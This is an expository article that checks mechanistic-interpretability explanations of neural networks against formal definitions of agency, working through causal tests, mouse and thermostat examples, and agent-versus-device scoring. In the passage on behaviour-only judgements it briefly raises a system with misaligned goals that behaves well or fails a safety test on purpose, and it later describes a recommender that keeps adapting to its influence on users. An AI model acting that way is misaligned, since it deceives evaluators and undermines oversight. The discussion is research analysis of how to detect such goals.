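# Checking mechanistic explanations of neural networks against formal definitions of agency

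## What a definition of agency and an explanation of a network each claim

Here, an agent is a system that acts as if it were trying to bring about some outcome. A person is the standard example and a stone the standard counterexample, with thermostats, chess programs and neural networks somewhere in between. Researchers in philosophy and computer science have proposed formal definitions of agency for these cases. Each definition supplies a criterion of agency, a formal rule that takes data about a system and returns a verdict, such as "agent", "device" or a score for goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a tendency to bring about some outcome explains the system's actions. The data record what the system does, either in its usual surroundings or after an experimenter has changed something.

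Other researchers study how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network performs some task well. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by finding the internal parts that produce a given behaviour, and they sometimes give those parts names such as "goal" or "planner".

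Formal definitions of agency and mechanistic explanations can both lead to claims about the same network, the first by studying it from the outside and the second by studying its internals. Comparing these claims requires some terms from both fields.

### Policy, utility and intervention

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a Mr Jones who waters his lawn because he wants green grass. Some invented numbers make the example exact. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days, that Mr Jones can see the weather, and that the grass is green on any day when it rains or he waters. Write R for rain, W for watering and G for green grass, each equal to 1 or 0:

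- R = 1 with probability 0.3, and 0 otherwise
- W = 1 if R = 0, and 0 otherwise
- G = 1 if R = 1 or W = 1, and 0 otherwise

These three lines form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that sets its value from other variables and chance. The second line is Mr Jones's policy, the rule (possibly random) that gives his action for each thing he may observe. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. If green grass adds 1 and watering for a day subtracts 0.2, then U = G − 0.2W, and Mr Jones's policy gives him an average utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 a day. Watering every day would give him 0.8, and never watering would give him 0.3.

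An intervention sets a variable, or the equation that determines it, from outside to see what else changes. If a neighbour shuts off the sprinkler on a randomly chosen day, W becomes 0 whatever the weather. The grass is then green only if it rains, and the chance of rain is still 30 per cent, even though in the ordinary record it rains on every day without watering. Now suppose a contractor lays a lawn that stays green without water, so the third line becomes G = 1. Mr Jones's old policy still scores 0.86, but never watering would score 1. If he stops watering once he learns about the new grass, an observer has good reason to think he was watering to keep the grass green, whereas if he carries on, habit is the better explanation.

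If the contractor swaps the lawn overnight and Mr Jones waters it the next morning without knowing, the observer learns nothing about his goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

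### Dennett's stances

The formal definitions all derive from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. In the physical stance, the player predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, the player predicts from what each functional part is for, assuming that every part does its job. In the intentional stance, the player attributes certain information and goals to the machine and predicts the move that would be most rational given both. Dennett thought the first two were already hopeless in practice against the best chess machines of the time, but the third worked.

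In 1971 Dennett left open whether such a machine really has beliefs and desires. But in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. On his account, we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He had to exclude objects like a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. He argued that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

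Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalised two of Dennett's stances. They describe a system both as a device, specified directly by its input-output rule, and as an agent, specified by the goal it optimises, then compute the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. Kenton and colleagues present their own definition of agency as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

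Definitions of agency that share an origin can still disagree about the same system. Dennett treats the thermostat as a minimal case of an intentional system. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. However, the thermostat together with the people who designed it is an agent. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on the definition used and on what is included in the system.

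Orseau and colleagues set aside the design stance, which is the stance closest to interpretability research. An explanation that divides a network into parts with functions is a design-stance description, which researchers recover after the fact because the network had no designer in the ordinary sense. Checking such an explanation against a criterion of agency requires moving from a description of parts and functions to one in terms of goals.

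### What an explanation of a network claims

A circuit is a set of internal parts of a network, with their connections, that researchers believe carries out a particular computation. A mechanistic explanation describes how circuits produce a behaviour, and researchers test it by intervening on those circuits. They usually study a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the software around it, to refer to things that exist in the network, to trace causes step by step from input to output, and to be open to refutation.

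Two recurring tools are probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Activation patching replaces internal activity in one run of the network with activity from another run to see whether the output changes, which can give evidence that the network uses the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want evidence of both presence and use before they call a pattern of activity a representation. They also require that an experimenter be able to make the network err in a predictable way by patching in the wrong information.

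In a recent example of such work, *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave multi-step programming tasks to a coding language model, a network that generates text. They found internal activity that encodes the next step before the model starts to write it. This activity was in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. When they inserted these outputs into a separate run of the model, it produced a recognisable description of the coming step about 60 per cent of the time if the outputs came from the end of the preceding line, and more than 90 per cent of the time if they came from the indentation that follows. When they copied activity from the indentation in a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in 96 per cent of cases. A second language model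 scored the results, giving credit for partial matches.

Sen Sharma and colleagues call these components goal heads because the encoding meets three conditions, which they base on Michael Bratman's philosophy of planning: it forms before the action, it allows different means in different settings, and it lasts while the action is under way. This standard is clear, and the patching results are strong evidence that the encoding affects what the model writes. But the heads are not indispensable, since the model still completed most steps when the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, and performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. They also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a sub-goal when they meet an obstacle. The experiments did not test whether the model is an agent, and the name "goal head" does not imply that it is.

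### The adequacy condition

The comparison requires that a correct and complete explanation of a network's goal-directed behaviour be enough to determine whether the network meets the chosen criterion for agency.

In symbols, let S be the set of situations and changes over which the criterion applies. Let N(S) be what the network does across them and E(S) what a researcher works out from the explanation alone, without running the network. If C is a criterion that takes behaviour as its data, the condition is

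C(E(S)) = C(N(S)),

within an agreed margin when the verdict is a score. "Complete" here means complete over S. An account of how a maze-solving network steers through mazes with the cheese in one corner may be perfectly good and still supply nothing from which to derive its behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere.

Failing the adequacy condition is more informative than meeting it. If E(S) and N(S) were the same, C would have to return the same verdict for both, so a mismatch means that the explanation gets the behaviour wrong somewhere in S, unless there is a mistake in the measurements or the derivation. A match is weaker evidence, because two quite different patterns of behaviour can both be classified as "agent". A table of the network's inputs and outputs would also meet the condition, as would a copy of its weights, though neither explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish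 behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The adequacy condition tests only the outputs, so evidence for the steps has to come from interventions on the circuit.

The condition is useful mainly because the name a study gives a circuit needs to be checked against a standard from outside that study. Interpretability researchers do not yet share such a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists six research orientations with different goals and assumptions and proposes a common framework for judging claims. A formal criterion of agency at least comes from people who had no stake in the circuit.

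Judging agency from behaviour alone also has a limit, because it leaves the cause of the behaviour open. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it should not be called an agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more worrying case, in which a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. Knowing the circuit behind the behaviour could help to tell such cases apart.

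The first serious reason for doubt is that the definitions were not about internals. Dennett insisted on distinguishing the empirical claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour from the empirical claim that a similar pattern inside the head produces it. He regarded the first as confirmed beyond scepticism and the second as a reasonable bet. A network could count as an agent under such a definition by following many small rules, none of which corresponds to a goal.

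This objection applies to a stronger requirement than the adequacy condition, which requires only an explanation from which we can work out the behaviour, and so the verdict. An accurate account of a thousand small rules would meet that condition, even if no part was labelled "goal". Dennett himself thought that behaviour limits how a system can be organised internally. A thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the speed of a train, but as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer and fewer internal organisations could produce its behaviour. We should therefore be able to infer more about a system's internal organisation from a verdict based on many varied tests than from one based on a few.

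Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the verdicts themselves. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a definition that compares behaviour with the optimum cannot distinguish wandering aimlessly from pursuing cheese without further qualification. They also ask how to separate the goal of eating this piece of cheese from the goal of eating any cheese, or of not being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness records only how well a formal model fits a system. The adequacy condition can be kept even if they are right, because both sides of the equation use the same criterion, but agreement between the two sides would not show that the criterion was a good one.

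The remaining doubts are practical. *Position* (2026), which favours behavioural tests, argues that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but that its findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. This is partly a problem of scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a mechanistic explanation covers the network, while what acts in the world is usually a larger system that includes a sampling procedure, tools and sometimes several networks. A correct explanation of one network may therefore not settle whether the larger system is an agent.

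### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Research on interpretability and research on agency use "mechanism" to mean different things. In interpretability, it means internal parts and how they work together. In Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency, a mechanism variable determines how another variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for Mr Jones's lawn specifies how the grass responds to water, and the one for his sprinkler specifies his watering policy without referring to anything in his brain.

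For a neural network, the mechanism variable behind its actions is its whole policy, and a circuit is part of how the network computes that policy. "Intervening on the mechanism" can therefore mean either changing the effects of actions and checking whether the policy adapts, or patching a few attention heads while the environment stays the same. Neither experiment's results can substitute for the other's. Below, "mechanism variable" always has the causal sense, and "circuit" or "part" refers to something inside the network.

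### The steps of the check

1. Choose a criterion of agency, and write down what data it takes and what form its verdict has.
2. Fix the system and the tests. Decide whether the system is the frozen network, the network together with its training, or the network together with its tools, then list the candidate goals and the changes to make.
3. State the explanation as a causal model of the circuit, and test by intervention whether that model correctly predicts what happens in the network, a relation known as causal abstraction.
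4. Work out from the explanation alone what the system would do in every test, and derive the verdict. Record both before looking at the measured behaviour.
5. Run the same tests on the system itself and apply the criterion to the results.
6. Compare the behaviour as well as the two verdicts. Where they differ, look for the fault in the measurements, in the derivation, in the explanation or in its scope. If they agree on a verdict that seems plainly wrong, as it would for the rock in the pipe, reconsider the criterion.

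## The causal test: does the policy change when actions have different effects?

The first step is to choose a criterion of agency. The causal definition from Kenton and colleagues is a natural place to start because, like research on circuits, it relies on interventions. An experimenter changes the effects of a system's actions, lets the system take account of the change, and checks whether its policy changes. The test classifies every variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal that some decision serves, or neither.

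### A mouse on ice

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it lands, and U is its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

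A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

For a mouse that chooses left, the probability is

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(2q − 1) − (1 − p)(2q − 1), so the advantage of going right is

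(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The factor 2p − 1 measures how far the mouse's choice controls where it lands, and is negative when the mouse usually lands on the opposite side. The factor 2q − 1 measures how much better the right-hand square is for getting cheese. The best choice depends on both:

| p | q | Advantage of going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | +0.4 | right |
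| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.4 | right |
| 0.5 | any value | 0 | either |
| any value | 0.5 | 0 | either |

As with Mr Jones's new lawn, changing p or q distinguishes a mouse that is after the cheese from one that always goes right, but only if the mouse can find out about the change.

### Mechanism variables

To put this into a causal model, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable, which they call object-level, exactly one mechanism variable, marked with a tilde. In the mouse example, X̃ sets the slip parameter p, Ũ sets the cheese parameter q, and D̃ is the mouse's policy. The result is a mechanised structural causal model.

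Arrows in such a model may also run from one mechanism variable to another, and these arrows are the evidence of agency. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that changing the odds on the cheese changes the mouse's policy. Causal modelling usually rules out such arrows by assuming that mechanisms are independent. For instance, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in flat and mountainous countries. A policy is an exception because it depends on how other parts of the world work.

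An arrow from X̃ to D̃ represents the effect of earlier trials on the policy, so the causation doesn't run backwards even though the mouse chooses before it slips. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times and it learns from earlier trials. An intervention on a mechanism variable, such as making the ice rougher, applies in every trial, and the experimenter records the policy once it has settled. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as lifting the mouse onto the left-hand square, happens in a single trial after the learning is over, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

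### Terminal edges

Both X̃ and Ũ affect the mouse's policy, yet the mouse cares about cheese and not about standing on the right. The definition needs a way to tell what a system values from what is merely useful to it, and for this it uses a structural mechanism intervention. This is a change to a variable's mechanism that stops the variable depending on its object-level causes (its "parents"):

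Pr(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

Here "do" marks a value the experimenter sets from outside. The mouse example contains two such interventions. Setting p = 0.5 makes the mouse equally likely to end up in either position, whatever it chooses, and setting q = 0.5 gives it a 50% chance of getting the cheese, wherever it ends up.

The children of a variable are the object-level variables that it directly influences. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

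- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after structural mechanism interventions have removed the effects of W on its children.
- Ṽ does not respond to W̃ after structural mechanism interventions have removed the effects of V on its children.

The condition on the children of W establishes that W matters for its own sake rather than for its downstream effects, and the condition on the children of V establishes that V adapts because of the effects it has.

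The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal. U has no children to remove, and the mouse still changes its choice when q moves from 0.9 to 0.1. Setting p = 0.5 cuts the mouse's choice off from its position, so the advantage (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is zero for every q and a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the condition on the children of W (here X). Setting q = 0.5 cuts the cheese off from the mouse's position, so the advantage is zero for every p. The mouse then no longer responds to how slippery the ice is, because its position matters only as a means of getting cheese.

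The condition on the children of V is strict. Suppose a mouse steps towards the likelier side for cheese out of habit, and keeps doing so when p = 0.5 and its choice has no effect. The arrow from Ũ to its policy would not be terminal, even if the habit worked well on ordinary ice. An observer might reasonably call that mouse a slightly inefficient agent, but the formal test makes no allowance for this inefficiency.

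### From experiments to a labelled graph

Two algorithms turn these definitions into a procedure. In Algorithm 1, the experimenter takes every ordered pair of variables W and V, including both object-level and mechanism variables, and varies W while holding all the others fixed. If the distribution of V changes for at least one setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. The mouse model has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs, and seven of those pairs get an arrow. Two arrows are D → X and X → U, three run from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable, and the other two are X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.

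If the graph does not have the form of a mechanised model, for example because an object-level variable influences a mechanism variable, the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise it labels the arrows between mechanism variables. It marks an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ as terminal if Ṽ responds to W̃ while W is cut off from its children. It then removes the mark if Ṽ also responds while V is cut off from its own children.

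Algorithm 2 uses the labelled graph to classify variables and group them into agents. If a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, it classes V as a decision and W as a utility. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, this gives one decision (D), one utility (U) and one chance variable (X). In a model where X causes Y, Y causes Z and nothing adapts, no edges run between mechanism variables, so the algorithm finds no agent.

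The procedure takes a lot of computation. In the comments on the forum post presenting the work, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the algorithm may have to try every combination of values of the remaining variables. With N two-valued variables there are 2^(N−2) such combinations, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Kenton suggested grouping variables together to reduce their number. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the value of the work is mainly conceptual and that the existence of a practical algorithm is almost irrelevant to it. DeepMind's summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), describes the algorithms as a precise experimental process for assessing whether a system contains an agent, which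 is fair for a small simulated system.

### What the theorem guarantees

Algorithm 2 will find a decision under fairly mild conditions. The model must include the utility, or something on the way to it, and the utility must matter enough to shape the policy. The experimenter must also have interventions that change the best policy and must carry them out in a way to which the system can respond. Under these conditions the algorithm may still report decisions that are not there. To exclude such false positives, Kenton and colleagues make five stronger assumptions:

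1. If one links each agent's decisions to those of its utilities that they influence, every connected group in the result contains exactly one agent's decisions and utilities, with at least one of each.
2. Whatever the mechanism interventions, every agent maximises its expected utility at every decision, given what the other agents do.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among policies that score equally well, so that it never switches between them for no reason.
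4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanism variables.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

By Theorem 1, if a system is a game between agents and satisfies all five conditions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the game exactly, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which agent each belongs to.

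The proof constructs an experiment for each decision D. By assumption 1, there is a path from D to one of the agent's utilities U. By assumption 5, the experimenter can make every variable along this path copy the one before it, so that U equals 1 when D equals 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent then chooses D = 1. If the experimenter inverts the last step, the agent chooses D = 0, so its policy responds to the mechanism of U. If the experimenter cuts D off from its children, all policies score the same, and assumption 3 keeps the agent from switching. The edge from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal. A variable that is not a utility cannot have an outgoing terminal edge, because once it is cut off from its children it cannot affect any agent's expected utility.

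The theorem is correct, but much of its content comes from assumption 4, that only decisions respond to the world in this pattern. The theorem shows that the algorithms can recover agents from experiments without prior information about where they are. It gives no independent reason to think that everything with a terminal edge should be called an agent. Assumption 2 also requires an agent to find the best policy after every possible change. No real animal or trained network does this, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though a mouse that usually adapts may still pass the test.

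### One agent or two?

The number of agents that the algorithms report depends on the level of detail in the model. Kenton and colleagues show this with actor-critic learning, a common way to train a system by reward. The critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. In the simplest version, the action A affects a state S, and the state determines a reward R. The critic's output Q is a list with one estimate for each action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the action taken. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

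Suppose two actions have rewards 0 and 1. The critic outputs (0, 1) and the actor takes the second action. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's outputs fixed, the actor still takes the second action, because it responds only to those outputs. If the critic can also adapt, it outputs (1, 0) and the actor switches to the first action. The mechanism of the state therefore has an arrow to the critic's policy but not to the actor's, which it affects only through the critic. There are two separate terminal edges, from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃, so the algorithms identify two agents with different utilities.

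If the model leaves out the critic and contains only the action, the state and the reward, the same swap makes the system change its action. This model has one agent, whose utility is the reward. The descriptions with and without the critic are both accurate. Kenton wrote in the forum discussion that he expected this kind of simplification to leave at least one agent, even if it changed the number of agents, though he had no results to prove it. Similarly, a circuit-level account of a network could describe an "evaluator" and a "chooser" where a behavioural test finds a single agent, and the two accounts would not conflict.

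An incorrect graph can mislead people about what a system is trying to influence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could plausibly draw the actor-critic system with the critic as the only agent. Someone analyzing incentives from that graph would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, but the system as a whole is. In another example, engineers want to stop a content recommender from shifting its users' opinions to get more clicks, so they score it on the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on real clicks. If they fitted that model to records of how past users reacted, a change in how content sways people would alter the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would still be adapting to its influence on people, although the usual diagram of its goals does not show this.

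### Where the algorithms go wrong

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases that violate assumption 1 and cause Algorithm 2 to give a wrong answer, though they believe Algorithm 1 produces the right graph in both.

Algorithm 2 can mistake several agents for one when they share a utility. In an assistance game, for example, a human knows what she wants, and a robot that does not know tries to help by watching what she does. Both receive the same utility. Because terminal edges connect all their decisions to that utility, the algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent. A possible fix is to check whether this supposed single agent could remember enough of what it knew at earlier decisions, but the paper leaves this for later work.

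The other case involves a decision that does not affect the utility it is meant to increase. For example, a fruit grower might plant flowers so that her neighbour will find it worth keeping bees, which will then pollinate her trees. The neighbour orders his hives before he can see what she has planted, but he knows her habits. Her policy therefore affects her crop by changing his policy and so the number of bees, even though no single planting does. Algorithm 2 classifies her planting as chance because no path runs from that decision to her own utility. Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude choosing a policy for its effect on someone else's policy. This is a substantial gap, because much human behaviour works this way, including promises, threats and the care of a reputation.

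Other critics object that the test depends on dividing variables into object-level and mechanism variables, but the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the same mouse can be modelled with the same causal structure but no variable designated as a mechanism, and the algorithms then find no agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that the all-or-nothing verdict conflicts with Dennett's view of agency as a matter of degree, and they propose a graded score instead. Two of them, Matt MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

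Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal models of agents, made a related point in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues. Applying the test to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and he doubted that there is an objective answer for a spinal reflex or for an ant that fights to protect its queen. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more clearly than it showed how to identify them. Everitt replied that when the same situation recurs, whatever stays constant across many rounds is a mechanism, and whatever varies between rounds is object-level. This works well for a network in training, which goes through very many similar episodes, but is less helpful for a system that faces a situation only once.

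### The rock in the pipe

Observing a system's behavior isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and water gets past it. The causal graph therefore has no arrow from the mechanism of the pipe to the size of the rock, so the rock is not an agent.

They aim the argument at the definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which an agent is, roughly, a system whose behaviour has a shorter description in terms of a goal than as a direct rule. This definition depends only on actual behaviour, so it could classify the rock as an agent. They also see a problem with very simple systems. A mouse that chooses once between left and right has a policy that takes one bit to write down, and no description in terms of a goal can be shorter. Under the causal definition,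 even a system with a one-bit policy can count as an agent if the policy changes when its actions have different effects.

The rock example supports testing systems under changed conditions, but it gives less support to the causal definition in particular. An experimenter could widen the pipe, record what happens and apply a criterion that scores behaviour to all the records. The rock would then do badly at blocking pipes by that criterion too. The rock passes as an agent because it was observed in a narrow set of conditions, and a wider set would help almost any definition. MacDermott and colleagues' own score applies to the conditions in which a system was observed, but they suggest that testing under changed conditions may distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

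### Detecting an agent from records

Interventions are often impossible, so *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) looks for traces that an agent leaves in data collected without them. In the main example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and neither affects the other. A causal graph of this shape implies that the weather and the state of the heater are statistically independent. If the heater tends to be on in cold weather, then either the graph is missing an arrow or someone is operating the heater to influence the temperature.

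An intentional intervention models an agent's action as setting a variable X according to the value that a goal variable Y would have had if the agent had not acted. This requires two copies of the causal model that share the same chance events. One copy describes what would have happened without the agent, which nobody observes, and the other describes what did happen after the agent set X. Together, the copies form a structural final model. Arrows between the copies run only from the unobserved one to the observed one, so the model has no loops. The construction assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts before conditions have time to change.

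In the simulation, the weather W and the heater H are each 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the temperature is T = W + H plus negligible noise. When present, the agent sets the heater to 1 if T would otherwise have been below 0.5, and to 0 if not. A statistical test on 10,000 samples found W and H independent without the agent and dependent with it. It follows from the equations that the agent's heater is on half the time in cold weather and never in warm weather.

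The same equations show that an agent can be detectable without being good at its task. When the weather is cold and the heater would have been on anyway, T would have been 1, so the agent's rule sets the heater to 0 and leaves the room cold. The room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. This is consistent with the theory because Compagno and Zennaro deliberately do not require agents to be rational, but it means that the statistical trace on which detection depends can come from an agent that achieves nothing.

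An agent can also succeed without changing the data, if it always does exactly what would have happened anyway. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to an old puzzle about a person who lowers an arm at exactly the speed it would have fallen. They therefore claim only that an unexpected dependence is enough to show that an agent has acted, and that the lack of one doesn't show that no agent has. Even an unexpected dependence is enough only if the graph is right, because an automatic switch wired to a weather sensor would produce the same dependence.

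Compagno and Zennaro use experiments to find out what an agent wants. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and they ask which effect a person smokes for. Their simulated smoker, who wants pleasure, smokes about 60 per cent of the time according to their equations. The smoker continues at that rate when an experimenter removes the damage, but stops completely when the experimenter removes the pleasure. Terminal edges separate what an agent values from side effects in a similar way, although Compagno and Zennaro do not discuss that definition. They do object to models that include an intention as an extra variable, because an arrow from the desired effect back to the action creates a loop. This objection is weaker against mechanised models, which allow loops only among mechanism variables and can explain them by repeated trials. However, mechanised models need those repeated trials,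 while structural final models do not.

For a trained network, the smoking experiment is more useful than the heater test. A network's output depends on its input by construction, so any accurate causal graph of the system already contains that arrow, and no unexpected dependence will appear. But an experimenter can still change one consequence of the network's actions at a time and see which change alters its behaviour. Compagno and Zennaro call the search for a system's aims teleological interpretability, to distinguish it from mechanistic interpretability, which recovers the calculations behind the behaviour.

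### What the test requires of a circuit

Suppose researchers report that a circuit makes a mouse-controlling network pursue cheese. For their explanation to qualify the network as an agent under the causal test, it has to predict a policy that follows the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The system must therefore reflect both how the mouse's choices affect where it lands and how good each landing place is for getting cheese. A probe that finds the odds of the cheese being in each place in the network's activity detects at most one of these.

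The network also has to combine p and q in the right way. Going right is best when p and q are both above one half or both below it. A circuit that compares a weighted sum of p and q with a threshold cannot reproduce this pattern, whatever fixed weights it uses. So an explanation that lists a "slipperiness" feature and a "cheese" feature is incomplete unless it also covers how one reverses the effect of the other.

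Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalize the first part of this requirement with a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* that is also presented in *Math for AI safety* (2026). The theorem concerns an agent that learns which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. The agent's regret is how much less utility its policy achieves than the best policy for the changed environment. For example, a mouse that goes right when p = 0.25 and q = 0.9 has a regret of 0.4. If the regret is at most δ under every intervention in a sufficiently rich set, then for almost all environments the theorem covers, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The bound on the model's error shrinks to zero as δ does. A network that keeps succeeding when the effects of its actions change must therefore contain a world model in some form.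 The theorem does not show where the model is, and the information could be spread across the whole network.

How the system learns of a change is a separate matter. It might read p and q from its input, infer them from recent trials, or go through further training. A frozen network with no access to the change cannot adapt to it, so Kenton and colleagues count most trained policies as agents only together with the training that produced them.

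Finally, the circuit's response to the cheese has to disappear when the mouse's choice makes no difference. With p = 0.5, moving the cheese from one side to the other must not change the policy. An explanation in which a cheese signal drives the choice directly, and nothing switches that signal off on such ice, predicts that the policy will still change. That explanation therefore implies that the network is not an agent.

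## Scoring behaviour as that of an agent or a device

The causal test requires a system that can respond when the effects of its actions change, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer. Other criteria of agency use a system's behaviour in its usual environment, so they also apply to a frozen network, and they return a probability or a score. They differ in what they compare the behaviour with: a direct input-output rule, random choice, or the best a system of the same ability could do.

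### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau and colleagues take a record of a system's inputs and outputs at successive time steps and calculate how probable the outputs were under two hypotheses. Let M_d be that probability if the system is a device and M_g the probability if it is an agent. They treat the hypotheses as equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

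Each hypothesis covers many possible systems. A device is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next output from the history so far. M_d is a weighted average over such rules, and M_g is a weighted average over goals:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, rule d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(outputs | inputs, goal u)

The weights are prior probabilities, which an observer assigns to each rule or goal before seeing the record.

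To fill in the term for a single goal, the observer works out which action would serve it best at each step. Actual agents make mistakes, so the model picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose there are A possible actions, exactly one is best at each step, and the system chose it K times out of T. Then

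P(outputs | inputs, goal) = ∫ (1 − ε)^K (ε / (A − 1))^(T − K) dε = 1 / [(A − 1)^(T − K) × (T + 1) × C(T, K)],

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K steps out of T. For ten steps with four possible moves, a perfect record has probability 1/11. One mistake lowers this to 1/(3 × 11 × 10) = 1/330, which is still about 3,000 times better than guessing at random, at 1/4^10.

In the experiments, a device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts, and the model learns how likely each move is separately for each context. If the system visits one context ten times and always makes the same move, the model gives that sequence of moves probability 1/286. If it visits ten different contexts once each, the probability is 1/4^10, no better than guessing. The device description therefore scores well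 when the system repeats the same move in the same context, and badly when the system's immediate surroundings do not explain its next move.

### Trajectories in a grid

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the only candidate goals. The table gives negative log-likelihoods (the negatives of the probabilities' natural logarithms), so the description with the lower number is better.

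| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

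The difference between the columns gives the odds. For the straight path it is 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the wall-follower it is 25.46, although Orseau and colleagues print 17.24. One of their numbers must be wrong, but either difference strongly favours the device description.

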